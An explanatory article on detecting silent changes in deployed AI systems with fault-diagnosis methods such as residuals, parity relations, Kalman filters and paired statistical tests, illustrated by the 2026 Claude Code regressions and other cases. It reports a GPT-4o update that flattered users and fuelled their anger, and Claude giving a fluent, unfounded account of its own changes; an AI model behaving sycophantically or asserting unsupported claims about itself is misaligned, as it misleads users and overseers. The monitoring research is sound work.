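# Detecting silent changes in deployed AI systems with the methods of fault diagnosis

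## What can change in a deployed AI system without anyone noticing

A deployed AI system changes silently when no error appears and nobody tells the people who rely on it. For example, its developer may install new weights (the numbers a model learns in training), a bug may enter the software that runs the model, someone may edit its standing instructions, or users may begin to ask for different things. Engineers in aerospace and process control have worked on a similar problem since the early 1970s, under the name of fault diagnosis. They compare a running machine with a description of how the healthy machine behaves and examine the difference. Language models and agents (programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks) are harder to describe than pumps or gyroscopes, but the comparison is still possible. A case from the spring of 2026 illustrates the difficulties.

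### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. A developer types a request, and a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands until the job is done. The prompts, tools, memory and code that turn a model into a product are called its harness. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, appeared on April 23 and lists three separate changes, all in the harness.

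On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Reasoning is the text a model generates before it answers or acts. More reasoning generally improves results but takes longer, and at high effort the wait was sometimes so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. A dialog in the product explained the change, and most users kept the new default. Anthropic restored high as the default on April 7, after customers said they preferred the better answers.

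The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Anthropic keeps a temporary copy of each conversation, called a cache, so that the next request costs less and runs faster. The cache expires after an hour without activity, so the company decided to delete old reasoning once at that point to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the deletion ran again at every later turn. The model kept editing files with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. Each deletion also made the cache useless, which is probably why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

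On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a rather wordy model, and added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The line limited the model's text to 25 words between tool calls (such as reading a file or running a command) and its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

The caching bug got through Anthropic's human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by employees. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One experiment changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It calls the idle session a corner case, but the software developer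 Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, counted eleven such sessions open at the time and estimated spending more time in them than in fresh ones.

Internal testing missed the effect of the length limit because the tests were too narrow. They had shown no regression over several weeks. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. That was enough to justify deleting a line, but it was a small drop given that users were cancelling subscriptions.

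Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so together the complaints looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Outsiders had the same difficulty. On the day the length limit shipped, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) included the theory that nothing had declined and that people had grown used to a tool that once felt magical. Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026) reports that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

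### One user's audit

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), by benvanik on the code-sharing site GitHub, covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1. According to a note at the top of the text, Claude produced the analysis from the user's data. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo, whom PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies as senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD.

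Its most useful number is the ratio of files the agent read to edits it made, which was 6.6 until February 12 and 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The audit attributes this to a drop in reasoning, which it links to a setting that began to hide the model's reasoning from users in early March.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, disputed that link on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He wrote that the setting changed only the display. Since the saved transcripts no longer contained the reasoning, Claude may have wrongly concluded when it analysed them that the reasoning had not happened. He also wrote that from February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, the model set the length of its own reasoning, a change that is absent from Anthropic's later list.

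The weekly figures in the audit do not fit Anthropic's list of three causes very well. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The ratio then fell more slowly, to 1.6 by the end of March. The records stop on April 1, six days after the caching bug shipped and two weeks before the length limit was introduced. InfoQ judges that the reported symptoms "align closely" with the three causes, but this seems to overstate the match, since most of the measured decline came before any of them.

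The February switch is a better candidate, but there is too little data to settle the question. The audit's percentages imply fewer than 1,200 edits in the healthy period, compared with about 15,000 in the bad weeks of March. The user's work had also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more, across ten projects, by early March. The audit is therefore good evidence that something changed for this user, but it does little to show what changed.

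### Where change can occur

Control engineers describe a system by its dynamics, meaning the rule that turns inputs and stored state into outputs and new state. For Claude Code, the inputs are the user's messages and tool results, the stored state is the conversation so far, including any saved reasoning, and the outputs are text and tool calls. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the rule fixes only how likely each output is, and two runs can differ even when the rule stays the same. Lowering the effort changed how outputs follow from a given state, while the caching bug changed how the state carries over from one turn to the next, so the bug's effects grew as a session went on.

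A system can also behave differently because its state has changed, even though its rule has not. OpenAI found this in its coding agent, Codex, when it investigated users' complaints of a decline in the autumn of 2025. When a conversation nearly fills the amount of text the model can take in, Codex has the model summarise it and starts again from the summary, a step known as compaction. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's account of the investigation, reports that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and that a growing share of sessions used compaction. Together, these can lower average performance across all users even if nobody has changed the code.

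A deployed system's dynamics consist of its weights, serving stack and harness. The weights change when a developer trains the model further or replaces it. The developer usually names and announces the new version, but its habits may be unexpected. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company eventually traced the habit to a training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had favoured metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the uses of the word, but during training the habit spread at nearly the same relative rate to responses without it. Users and employees noticed the change in wording, though no evaluation score had dropped.

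The serving stack is the hardware and software that run the weights and return the outputs. The Codex team found two small faults in its own stack. Some older machines gave slightly worse results, and the team took them out of service. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in the step that picks each next word made the model switch languages mid-sentence.

Harness changes are the easiest to make because they often involve only editing a sentence or a default. The Claude Code case consists entirely of harness changes. InfoQ also cites Reddit users who worried that Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that this is visible only in detailed logs. One of them pointed out that a person at the keyboard sees a drop in quality at once, but in an automated pipeline nothing shows until "3 tasks downstream".

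The inputs and the task can also change, though they lie outside the system's dynamics. Inputs change when people bring different material or work in a different way. For example, the Codex team saw users connect more and more external tools to the agent, though it still recommends simple setups for the best results. The task changes when the right answer to the same input changes, even if the model stays the same. A question about who holds an office has a new answer after an election, and a line of code that was correct last month may fail after a library's next release.

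The last place a change can occur is in the monitor, which is whatever people use to judge the system. It is easy to forget because it is outside the system. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning, the audit could no longer measure the amount of reasoning directly and had to estimate it from another field in the logs. If the habituation theory had been right, the users would have been the monitor that changed.

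### Fault, failure and their neighbours

Most of the vocabulary of fault diagnosis applies to AI systems with little change. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a list from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) that goes back to a 1997 paper by Isermann and Ballé, defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation of at least one characteristic property or parameter" from the acceptable, usual or standard condition. It defines a failure as a permanent interruption of the system's ability to perform a required function. The maker of an AI system can restore it overnight, so here a failure means any inability to do the required job, however long it lasts. A system can have a fault without failing. Claude Code, for example, had a fault from March 26 but still produced working code for many people.

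Many changes are not faults. For example, the Codex team compared the raw input to the model across months of software versions and found two extra newlines around the description of the tools. Further analysis showed no effect on performance.

IFAC's list defines a disturbance as an unknown and uncontrolled input. Here it means any outside influence that changes the outputs even though no part of the system is faulty, such as a week in which users happen to upload very long files. In machine learning, distribution shift is a change in the inputs a system receives, or in which outputs are correct for them. It often lasts, and it can look much like a fault to someone who watches only the outputs.

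Degradation is a lasting decline in how well the system does its task, whatever the cause. A capability change is a rise or fall in what the system can do with proper elicitation, the researchers' term for drawing out a system's abilities through prompting, tools or further training. A system can degrade without losing capability. While medium effort was the default in Claude Code, ordinary performance was lower, but capability stayed the same because any user could restore high effort with a command.

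The word "unpermitted" causes most of the difficulty in these definitions. Anthropic had planned, tested and announced the lower effort setting, so by its own specification the change was not a fault, although it later regretted the decision. But some users missed the announcement. The change was silent for one developer, who replied to Cherny on Hacker News that they had not known of the new default until the quality of the output "nosedived", and had lost perhaps a day's work.

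A harder case is a deliberate update with effects its maker did not foresee. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI believes that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It began to withdraw the update on April 28.

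The new behaviour was a fault, even though the update had every authorisation it needed. The definition of a fault concerns a system's properties, and someone can permit an update without permitting every change it brings. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the new behaviour was an unpermitted deviation. This would be much less clear if the only standard had been user ratings, which were favourable. Whether a deliberate change counts as a fault depends on what someone wrote down beforehand, and many properties of a language model have no written standard.

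The users of a deployed model can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI also noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. A slightly too agreeable manner may do a lot of harm to someone in distress, even if it does little in a conversation about recipes. For a frozen model, such a change in users is a distribution shift, and there is also degradation if the answers serve the new users badly. There is no fault, because no part of the model has deviated from anything. One could also say that the required function has grown and the system now fails to perform it, since the definitions allow a system to fail without a fault. In practice, OpenAI could undo the sycophantic update by going back to the previous version, but that remedy is unavailable when only the users have changed.

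### Three vantage points

How much of this anyone can establish depends on their access, and the operator, the company that runs the system, has the most. In the Codex investigation, OpenAI's engineers could trace a single bad conversation to the machine that processed it. They ran evaluations on each type of hardware, checked whether these details were linked to users coming back, and reviewed more than a hundred past code changes in one component alone. They still found no single large cause. Operators can also miss problems because their staff often use a different version of the product from everyone else. In response, OpenAI moved all its employees onto the public version, and Anthropic moved a larger share of its employees onto it.

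An outsider sees only the system's outputs, its response times and the bill. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) states that users have no guarantee that the model behind an endpoint (the address to which a program sends its requests) stays the same, and that providers often change it without notice. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. All but three of these changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose users might reasonably expect stability. The changes are still only suspected. When the researchers asked providers to confirm some of the earlier ones, Lambda and Nebius AI both declined to give details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Outsiders do see how the system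 behaves in varied real use, including idle sessions, and Anthropic credits users' reports with making it possible to find the Claude Code problems.

The third vantage point is the system's own. In April 2026 the analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude about the complaints. According to the part of the reply that Axios printed, Anthropic had made changes that "objectively reduced default thinking depth across all surfaces including claude.ai", its general chat site. Anthropic's list covers Claude Code and two related products and does not mention claude.ai. The reply was fluent and partly right, but it shows no sign of being based on anything Claude could observe about itself. A model has no record of last month's default settings unless someone gives it one. If Cherny is right about the missing transcripts, the user audit has a similar weakness, because Claude read the evidence there too.

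### Residuals and alarms

The user who counted reads per edit was already doing a rough form of fault diagnosis. They expected 6.6 reads per edit, based on two good weeks, and complained because the figure in March was 2.0. Engineers call the description of healthy behaviour the nominal model (a "model" in the older sense, which may be a few equations or a single average). The residual is the difference between what the system did and what the nominal model predicted.

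Even a healthy system does not match its nominal model exactly, so someone has to set a threshold for how large a residual should raise an alarm. A false alarm is one raised when nothing relevant has changed. The complaints of April 2026 would have been a false alarm if users had only become harder to please, and so would an alert over two extra newlines. A missed detection is a real change that raises no alarm, such as the length limit during its weeks of internal testing. With the same monitor, a lower threshold gives fewer missed detections and more false alarms. Anthropic faced that choice in early March, when it had a stream of complaints and no clear way to tell whether there were more than usual.

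The size of a residual also depends on what people measure. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, a figure that covered defects, security problems and completed tasks (Nolan, citing Forbes). Anthropic's 3% came from one evaluation of one line in a prompt. The two numbers hardly conflict, because they compare different behaviour with different baselines.

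A monitor that detects a change may still raise the alarm late. The time between the change and the alarm is the detection delay. In the Claude Code case, the time from release to repair gives only an upper limit on this delay. It was 34 days for the lower effort setting, 15 days for the caching bug and four days for the length limit. Those figures include the time Anthropic spent finding the cause and, for the effort setting, deciding what to do.

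## Residuals: comparing a system with a model of itself

An expectation of 6.6 file reads per edit is about as simple as a nominal model can be, a single number that doesn't depend on what the user asked the agent to do. It is much like limit checking in industry, where someone picks a signal, such as a temperature, and acts when it passes a fixed level. Chen (1995), in *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*, describes limit checking as the most common method in practice and lists its weaknesses. Noise, a change in the inputs or new operating conditions can set off a false alarm. A single fault can also push many signals past their limits at once and so look like several faults. The remedy is a nominal model that predicts each signal from the others.

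### Relations in place of spare sensors

The traditional way to check a sensor is to install others that measure the same quantity. Fly-by-wire aircraft such as the Airbus A320 do this, and a voting scheme rejects a reading that differs from the rest. But the extra equipment costs money, takes up space and needs maintenance. With analytical redundancy, engineers instead check a sensor against measurements of other quantities, using the known relations between them.

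*Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (Chow, 1980) gives a simple example. A vehicle has one speed sensor and one acceleration sensor. The speed at the next reading should equal the present speed plus the acceleration multiplied by the time between readings. Suppose the speed is 100 metres per second, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared and the readings are half a second apart. The next speed should be 101 metres per second. If the speed sensor shows 104, the residual is 3, and at least one of the two sensors is probably wrong. This check does not require a duplicate of either sensor.

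This relation connects readings taken at different times, which Chow calls temporal redundancy. Direct redundancy connects readings taken at the same moment. Beard's *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (1971) illustrates it with gyroscopes. Three gyros at right angles measure how a body rotates. A fourth gyro mounted parallel to one of them can replace only that one, but a fourth mounted at an oblique angle to all three can replace any of them. The four readings then satisfy a fixed equation, and if any one gyro develops a fault, they will no longer satisfy it.

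Temporal redundancy can also reveal faults in actuators, the parts that drive a machine. For example, if engineers know how much speed a vehicle loses to friction and drag, they can predict its next speed from its present speed and the force they commanded from the engine. If the measured speed is lower than predicted and the speed sensor is working, the engine has delivered less force than commanded.

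Some relations are more reliable than others. The relation in the example follows from the definition of acceleration, so it holds for any aircraft in any weather. An aircraft's speed and acceleration are also related through the aerodynamic forces on it, but engineers know that relation only from measurements, and it can be rather inaccurate. Chow therefore recommends building residuals mainly on the parts of a system that people know well, an idea he takes from earlier work on aircraft sensors.

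Chen credits Beard with the original idea of replacing duplicate hardware with analytical redundancy. Beard wanted a system that could reorganise itself after a failure without idle spares, which required identifying the failed part. He proposed the detection filter, a running model of the system whose error signals indicate where the failure is. Jones (1973) worked on the same kind of filter in *Failure detection in linear systems*, and Chow credits both men with it.

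By 1975 there were enough methods for Alan Willsky of MIT to write *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems*, which appeared in a journal the following year. The survey covers filters made especially sensitive to failures, statistical tests on the errors of ordinary filters, and models in which the system jumps from one condition to another.

Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, divided failure detection into two stages, generating the residual and deciding whether to raise an alarm. They argued that protection against model errors belongs in the first stage, and they chose the relations with the smallest worst-case error. They called the whole set of available relations a "parity space". According to Chen, Mironovski had proposed essentially the same approach in 1979, in a paper that was hard to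 obtain and received little attention.

### The state-space model

To find such relations systematically, engineers write the system in a standard form. Gustafsson (2005), in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, uses this version:

```
x(t+1) = A x(t) + Bu u(t) + Bd d(t) + Bf f(t) + Bv v(t)
y(t)   = C x(t) + Du u(t) + Dd d(t) + Df f(t) + e(t)
```

The state x is whatever the system carries from one moment to the next. For a motor, it might be the shaft's angle and speed. The top line gives the next state, and the bottom line gives the sensor readings y. The matrix A determines how the state changes by itself, and C determines which parts of it the sensors measure. The B and D matrices show where the other signals enter.

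Of these five signals, the inputs u are known because they are the commands someone sent. The disturbances d, such as gusts on a wing, are unknown and may take any value, but the engineer knows where they act. The faults f are zero while the system is healthy. The noise v acts on the state, and the noise e acts on the sensor measurements. Both are random and average zero, and the engineer knows how widely they vary.

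Whether to count an outside influence as d or as v is partly a matter of choice. If it is counted as d, the residual is unaffected by it, whatever its value. But each disturbance removed this way uses up some of the redundancy, and Gustafsson notes that treating all the random influences on the state as d often leaves no residual at all.

The faults in this model are additive, meaning they add something to the state or to a reading. For example, a speed sensor may read one unit too high, or a motor may receive slightly more voltage than the controller commanded.

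### Removing the unknown state

The engineer cannot observe the state directly, so a surprising reading could come from a fault or from an unexpected state. The parity method avoids this problem by combining readings so that the state cancels out. In the simplest case, one sensor measures an unknown quantity x and another measures 2x. Twice the first reading minus the second is then always zero, whatever the value of x.

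For a system that changes over time, the calculation begins by collecting the last L readings into one long list, Y. The model makes it possible to write the whole list in terms of the state at the start of the window:

```
Y = O x(start) + Hu U + Hd D + Hf F + Hv V + E
```

Capital letters such as U and F stand for the same signals as before, collected over the window. The matrix O is C, CA, CA² and so on, stacked vertically, because the starting state x contributes Cx to the first reading, CAx to the second and CA²x to the third. The H matrices contain the effect of an input or a fault on the reading at the same moment and on every later reading in the window.

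The inputs are known, so the next step is to subtract their contribution, Hu U. What remains still contains the unknown starting state and the disturbances. To remove them, the engineer looks for a matrix W whose transpose Wᵀ (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged) gives zero when it multiplies both O and Hd. The residual is then

```
r = Wᵀ (Y − Hu U) = Wᵀ (Hf F + Hv V + E)
```

The middle expression contains only the readings, the inputs and the model, all of which the engineer has. The expression on the right contains only faults and noise, so when there are none, the residual is exactly zero, regardless of the system's initial state or any disturbances.

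Such a W exists if the window is long enough and there are more sensors than disturbances. Each additional moment adds one reading per sensor, while the number of unknowns in the starting state stays the same. With no disturbances and enough sensors to determine the state, the number of independent residuals is L times the number of sensors, minus the number of state variables.

### Observers and Kalman filters

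Another approach estimates the state instead of cancelling it. An observer is a copy of the model that runs alongside the machine and receives the same inputs. At each step it predicts the next reading. The difference between the actual and predicted readings is the residual, which the observer also uses to correct its estimate of the state. A Kalman filter is an observer that uses the known amounts of noise to set the size of the correction, making the estimate as precise as possible.

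*Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) describes how to use such a filter as a monitor. The engineer designs the filter assuming that the system will not change. Until the system changes, the filter's prediction errors are small and have no pattern, so past errors don't help predict the next one. After a change, the errors may grow or show a pattern.

The two approaches are closely related. Gustafsson applies a Kalman filter to the same window of data and removes the components of its error that are always zero. With no disturbances, the result has as many components as the parity residual and does not depend on the starting state, so it meets the definition of a parity residual. Nyberg and Nielsen, in *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*, extend the method of Chow and Willsky and show that, for linear systems,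 the extended version can produce every possible residual generator.

In practice the form of the residual still matters, because a fault can look very different over time. Chow compares three ways to predict the speed in the earlier example:

| How the next speed is predicted | Constant offset in the speed sensor | Constant offset in the accelerometer |
|---|---|---|
| From the previous speed reading and the acceleration | Appears for one reading, then vanishes | Stays constant |
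| From the very first speed reading and all accelerations since | Stays constant | Grows steadily |
| With a filter that corrects itself at each reading | Fades gradually | Settles at a constant level |

The speed sensor's offset disappears from the top row after a single spike because it is present in both the old reading and the new one, and so cancels. A monitor that misses the spike will not detect the offset later. Predicting from the first reading avoids this, but noise from the accelerometer accumulates, and someone eventually has to restart the prediction. The filter keeps the noise under control, but it gradually adjusts to the faulty sensor, so the faulty readings eventually look normal.

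### A motor with two faults

Gustafsson's example of a small electric motor is simple enough to work through by hand. The state consists of the shaft's angle and speed, and there is a sensor for each. The input is a voltage, and the readings are 0.4 seconds apart. His matrices are

```
A = |1   0.3297|     Bu = |0.0703|     C = |1   0|
    |0   0.6703|          |0.3297|         |0   1|
```

In each interval, the angle grows by 0.3297 times the speed plus 0.0703 times the voltage. The new speed is 0.6703 times the old speed plus 0.3297 times the voltage.

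A window of two moments contains four readings, and the unknown starting state accounts for two numbers, which leaves two residuals. One choice of W that Gustafsson gives is

```
Wᵀ = |-1   -0.3297   1   0|
     | 0   -0.6703   0   1|
```

The columns stand for the earlier angle, the earlier speed, the present angle and the present speed. In this case O is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) with A underneath. Multiplying Wᵀ by O gives A minus A, so the starting state cancels. Written out, the residuals are

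```
r1 = angle now − (earlier angle + 0.3297 × earlier speed + 0.0703 × earlier voltage)
r2 = speed now − (0.6703 × earlier speed + 0.3297 × earlier voltage)
```

After all the algebra, these are simply the errors in predicting the angle and the speed one step ahead.

If the motor receives one unit more voltage than the controller commanded, the angle comes out 0.0703 higher than predicted and the speed 0.3297 higher, so the residual is about (0.07, 0.33). If instead the speed sensor starts to read one unit too high, only the current reading is wrong at first, and the residual is (0, 1). From the next step on, the prediction also starts from a wrong reading, which raises the predicted angle by 0.3297 and the predicted speed by 0.6703, so the residual settles at about (−0.33, 0.33).

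A fault twice as large doubles both numbers but leaves their ratio the same. If one draws the residual as an arrow, its direction depends on which fault occurred and its length on how large the fault is. An arrow up and slightly to the right means extra voltage, and an arrow up and to the left means a bad speed sensor. (A constant offset in the angle sensor cancels after one step and leaves no arrow at all.)

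Gustafsson calls this pair "structured" residuals, although his definition requires the two arrows to be perpendicular, and here they are not. Combining r1 and r2 in two ways makes the arrows perpendicular. The sum r1 + r2 is 0.4 for the extra voltage and zero for the faulty sensor, so 2.5(r1 + r2) reacts only to the voltage. After the first time step, −2.5 r1 + 0.53 r2 reacts only to the sensor. In a simulation without noise, Gustafsson's structured residuals point to the right fault each time, but with only a little measurement noise they become much harder to read.

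### Models learned from healthy data

The motor's matrices come from physics, but many plants are too complicated to model that way. Chemical engineers sometimes measure thousands of variables without having a complete set of equations connecting them. They can instead record data while the plant is healthy and learn the relations from it.

Gustafsson compares methods that require different amounts of prior knowledge. If engineers know the form of the equations but not the parameter values, they can estimate those values from records of healthy operation. For the motor, the estimated model gave almost exactly the same residuals as the true model. Its set of relations was 0.007 away from the true set, on a scale where zero means the two are identical.

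Principal component analysis (PCA) requires much less, and it works without specifying which variables are inputs and which are outputs. It puts all the readings and inputs from a window into one list of numbers and uses the directions in which healthy lists vary most as the model. The residual is the part of a list that lies along the directions in which healthy lists hardly vary. A large residual means that the variables no longer move together as they used to.

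PCA did well despite what it leaves out. On the motor, the relations it found were 0.039 from the true ones, and it detected faults almost as often as the physical model. Gustafsson also simulated the vertical motion of an F-16 aircraft with three sensors and six possible faults. Both methods identified three of the faults every time and a fourth in 96% of cases. For a fault in the forward speed sensor, the physical model gave the correct diagnosis 72% of the time and PCA 67%. Neither could detect an offset in the altitude sensor.

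The user of PCA has to decide how many directions belong to the model. In the motor example, two, three and four were all plausible from the data. Theory recommends four, which leaves two residuals. Oddly, when Gustafsson chose two, which leaves four residuals, PCA detected faults better than the true physical model did. He attributes this to directions that are almost relations between the variables.

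The matrix Gustafsson prints shows that one of the additional residuals is very nearly the average angle over the window, and the other is very nearly the average speed. A monitor that uses them therefore reacts to an unusual position or speed. Both faults in the simulation change those averages, which is presumably why the additional residuals helped, but a healthy motor running at a new speed would also trigger the alarm. Gustafsson warns of this risk for operating conditions that are absent from the training data, and adds that PCA can confuse a change in the inputs with a change in the system. The physical model avoids that confusion because it predicts what the motor should do at any voltage.

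Chen points out that no model of a real physical system is perfectly accurate, so the residual is not exactly zero even when the machine is healthy. Model error can cause enough false and missed alarms to make a monitor useless, and much of the later research deals with telling it apart from real change.

### What carries over to language models

These methods were not developed for language models, and some of their premises hold much better than others. One premise is that the inputs are known. This is true for an operator, since everything the model receives in a conversation passes through the operator's own systems and can be logged. An outside user knows only their own messages and files, so if the company edits the system prompt, the user cannot subtract the effect of the edit.

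The unknown state is less of a problem for a language model than it was for the motor, because the model carries forward little between turns except the text of the conversation and temporary data computed from it. An operator can save that text and later start a second run from the same point, which nobody can do with an aircraft in flight. This is harder for an agent that edits files and uses outside services, because its state also includes a disk and perhaps other people's websites. The operator also has to restore the right states. The caching bug in Claude Code affected only sessions that had sat idle, so a test that always began with a fresh conversation would have missed it.

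The randomness in a language model's output is also easier to describe than sensor noise, which engineers have to estimate. Before each word, the model computes a probability for every candidate, so anyone who can see these probabilities knows almost exactly how much variation to expect. But the outputs are text, and a monitor can't subtract one paragraph from another. It first has to turn the text into numbers, such as the probability of a certain word, a test score or a count of file reads, and it will miss any change that doesn't affect the numbers chosen.

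The parity calculation itself does not work for neural networks, because it requires a linear system. The matrix W can cancel the motor's state only because the state enters every reading through the same fixed multiplication. In general, no such matrix exists for a neural network, because it applies many nonlinear steps. The assumption that faults are additive also fails. One extra unit of voltage adds the same two numbers to the residual whatever the motor is doing, but a change in a model's weights or prompt may have no effect on most requests and a large effect on a few, so it cannot be recognised by a fixed direction in the residual.

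The biggest loss in applying this method to a neural network is the short physical model. A network's weights describe it completely, so in one sense they are a perfect model of it, but predicting an answer from them takes about as much computing as producing the answer. A copy of the weights is therefore closer to a duplicate sensor than to the relation between speed and acceleration, so most of the saving that made analytical redundancy attractive is gone.

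Some dependable relations exist in the software around the network. If an agent reports that all tests pass, someone can run the tests and compare. If a cache works as intended, the cost of the next turn should be predictable from the length of the conversation and the time since the last message. The caching bug in Claude Code broke that relation, and users may have noticed the effect when they reached their usage limits early. A monitor that compared expected with actual cost might have caught the bug quickly, without judging the quality of the code. Chow's preference for well-known relations is good advice here too, but such relations cover only a small part of what an agent does, and they would not have revealed that Claude's answers were worse at medium effort.

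### Three substitutes for a physical model

For the rest of the system's behaviour, the expectation has to come from a stored reference, a second model or a learned predictor.

A stored reference is a set of fixed inputs and the answers that the healthy system gave, or the probabilities it assigned to them. It requires few resources, and because the inputs are fixed, users' changing habits cannot affect the result. Unlike the motor's equations, which apply to any voltage, a stored reference applies only to the inputs on its list and to the state in which each test begins. It also goes out of date whenever the operator makes a deliberate update. Someone then has to decide whether the new answers are healthy before storing them, which is what the reference was supposed to show.

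A second model can respond to any request, including one nobody anticipated. The closest match is a copy of the original weights that runs on trusted hardware and receives the same conversations as the deployed system. This is more expensive and loses some independence, because the copies share every flaw they had at the start and whatever else the operator feeds to both. If both had received the line that limited Claude's answers to 100 words, both would have written shorter answers and the residual would have stayed small. To detect such an edit, the operator has to preserve the old prompt along with the old weights. Users can make a copy only if the weights are public.

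A different model, perhaps from another company, is more independent, but two healthy models often give different answers, so the residual is large even when nothing is wrong. The second model may also change without notice.

Willsky describes a bank of filters, each of which assumes a different condition of the system, for example that nothing has changed or that a particular sensor has failed. The most likely condition is the one whose filter predicts best. An operator could do something similar with copies of the AI system that run at different effort settings or with different prompts. However, each copy adds to the cost, and the bank covers only the changes that someone thought to include.

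A learned predictor is a statistical model of healthy records. It can be as simple as an average number of reads per edit or as complex as a network that forecasts an agent's next action. It usually takes little compute to run and can handle new inputs as long as they resemble the old ones. Like PCA, it can fail to distinguish a change in the system from a change in how people use it. For example, the developer behind the Claude Code audit was running far more sessions at once by early March. A predictor trained on the earlier period might have raised an alarm then even if Claude had not changed.

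The predictor also treats everything in its training records as healthy, including any faults. Frequent retraining would reduce the false alarms caused by changing use, but the predictor would then gradually learn a lasting fault as normal, as Chow's self-correcting filter does.

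## Telling a real change from noise and from errors in the model

Whichever nominal model operators choose, they still have to set an alarm threshold that balances false alarms against missed changes. More data reduces both kinds of mistake, but collecting it from a running system usually delays the alarm.

Frequent testing produces many false alarms, even with a threshold that would be strict enough for a single experiment. Suppose a monitor checks a model every hour and raises an alarm when the result is so extreme that an unchanged model would produce it only 1% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a model that never changes will set off about 88 alarms a year. With 189 endpoints, the number in the hourly tracking study described earlier, there would be about 45 false alarms a day. To get only one a year from each endpoint, the operator would have to lower the threshold from 1% to about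 0.011%, and the monitor would then miss many small changes.

### How many tasks it takes to see a small decline

Suppose that one version of a model solves 70% of a certain kind of task and the next version solves 67%. To see the difference reliably, an operator who gives each version its own random set of tasks needs this many per version:

```
n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 2,960
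```

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a test for a drop only, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size. The second bracket measures how much the result of a single task varies. The formula divides by the square of the drop, so detecting a drop half as large requires about four times as many tasks. With 500 tasks per version, the same test would detect the three-point drop only about 27% of the time.

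Comparing two versions takes much less testing if both are given the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for both versions and some are easy for both, and this variation cancels out when the operator compares results task by task. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the "flips", the tasks that one version solves and the other fails. If the two versions are equally good, each flip is equally likely to favor either one. If the old version solved clearly more than half of the flips, the new one is probably worse.

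The variance per task is now roughly the share of tasks that flip. If 10% of them do, the operator needs

```
n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 690
```

Of those 690 tasks, about 69 would flip, with the new version losing about 45 and gaining about 24. Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed by less when flips are more common, for example because random word choice changes the answers from one run to the next. If the two results on each task were independent, about 43% of tasks would flip and pairing would not reduce the number needed.

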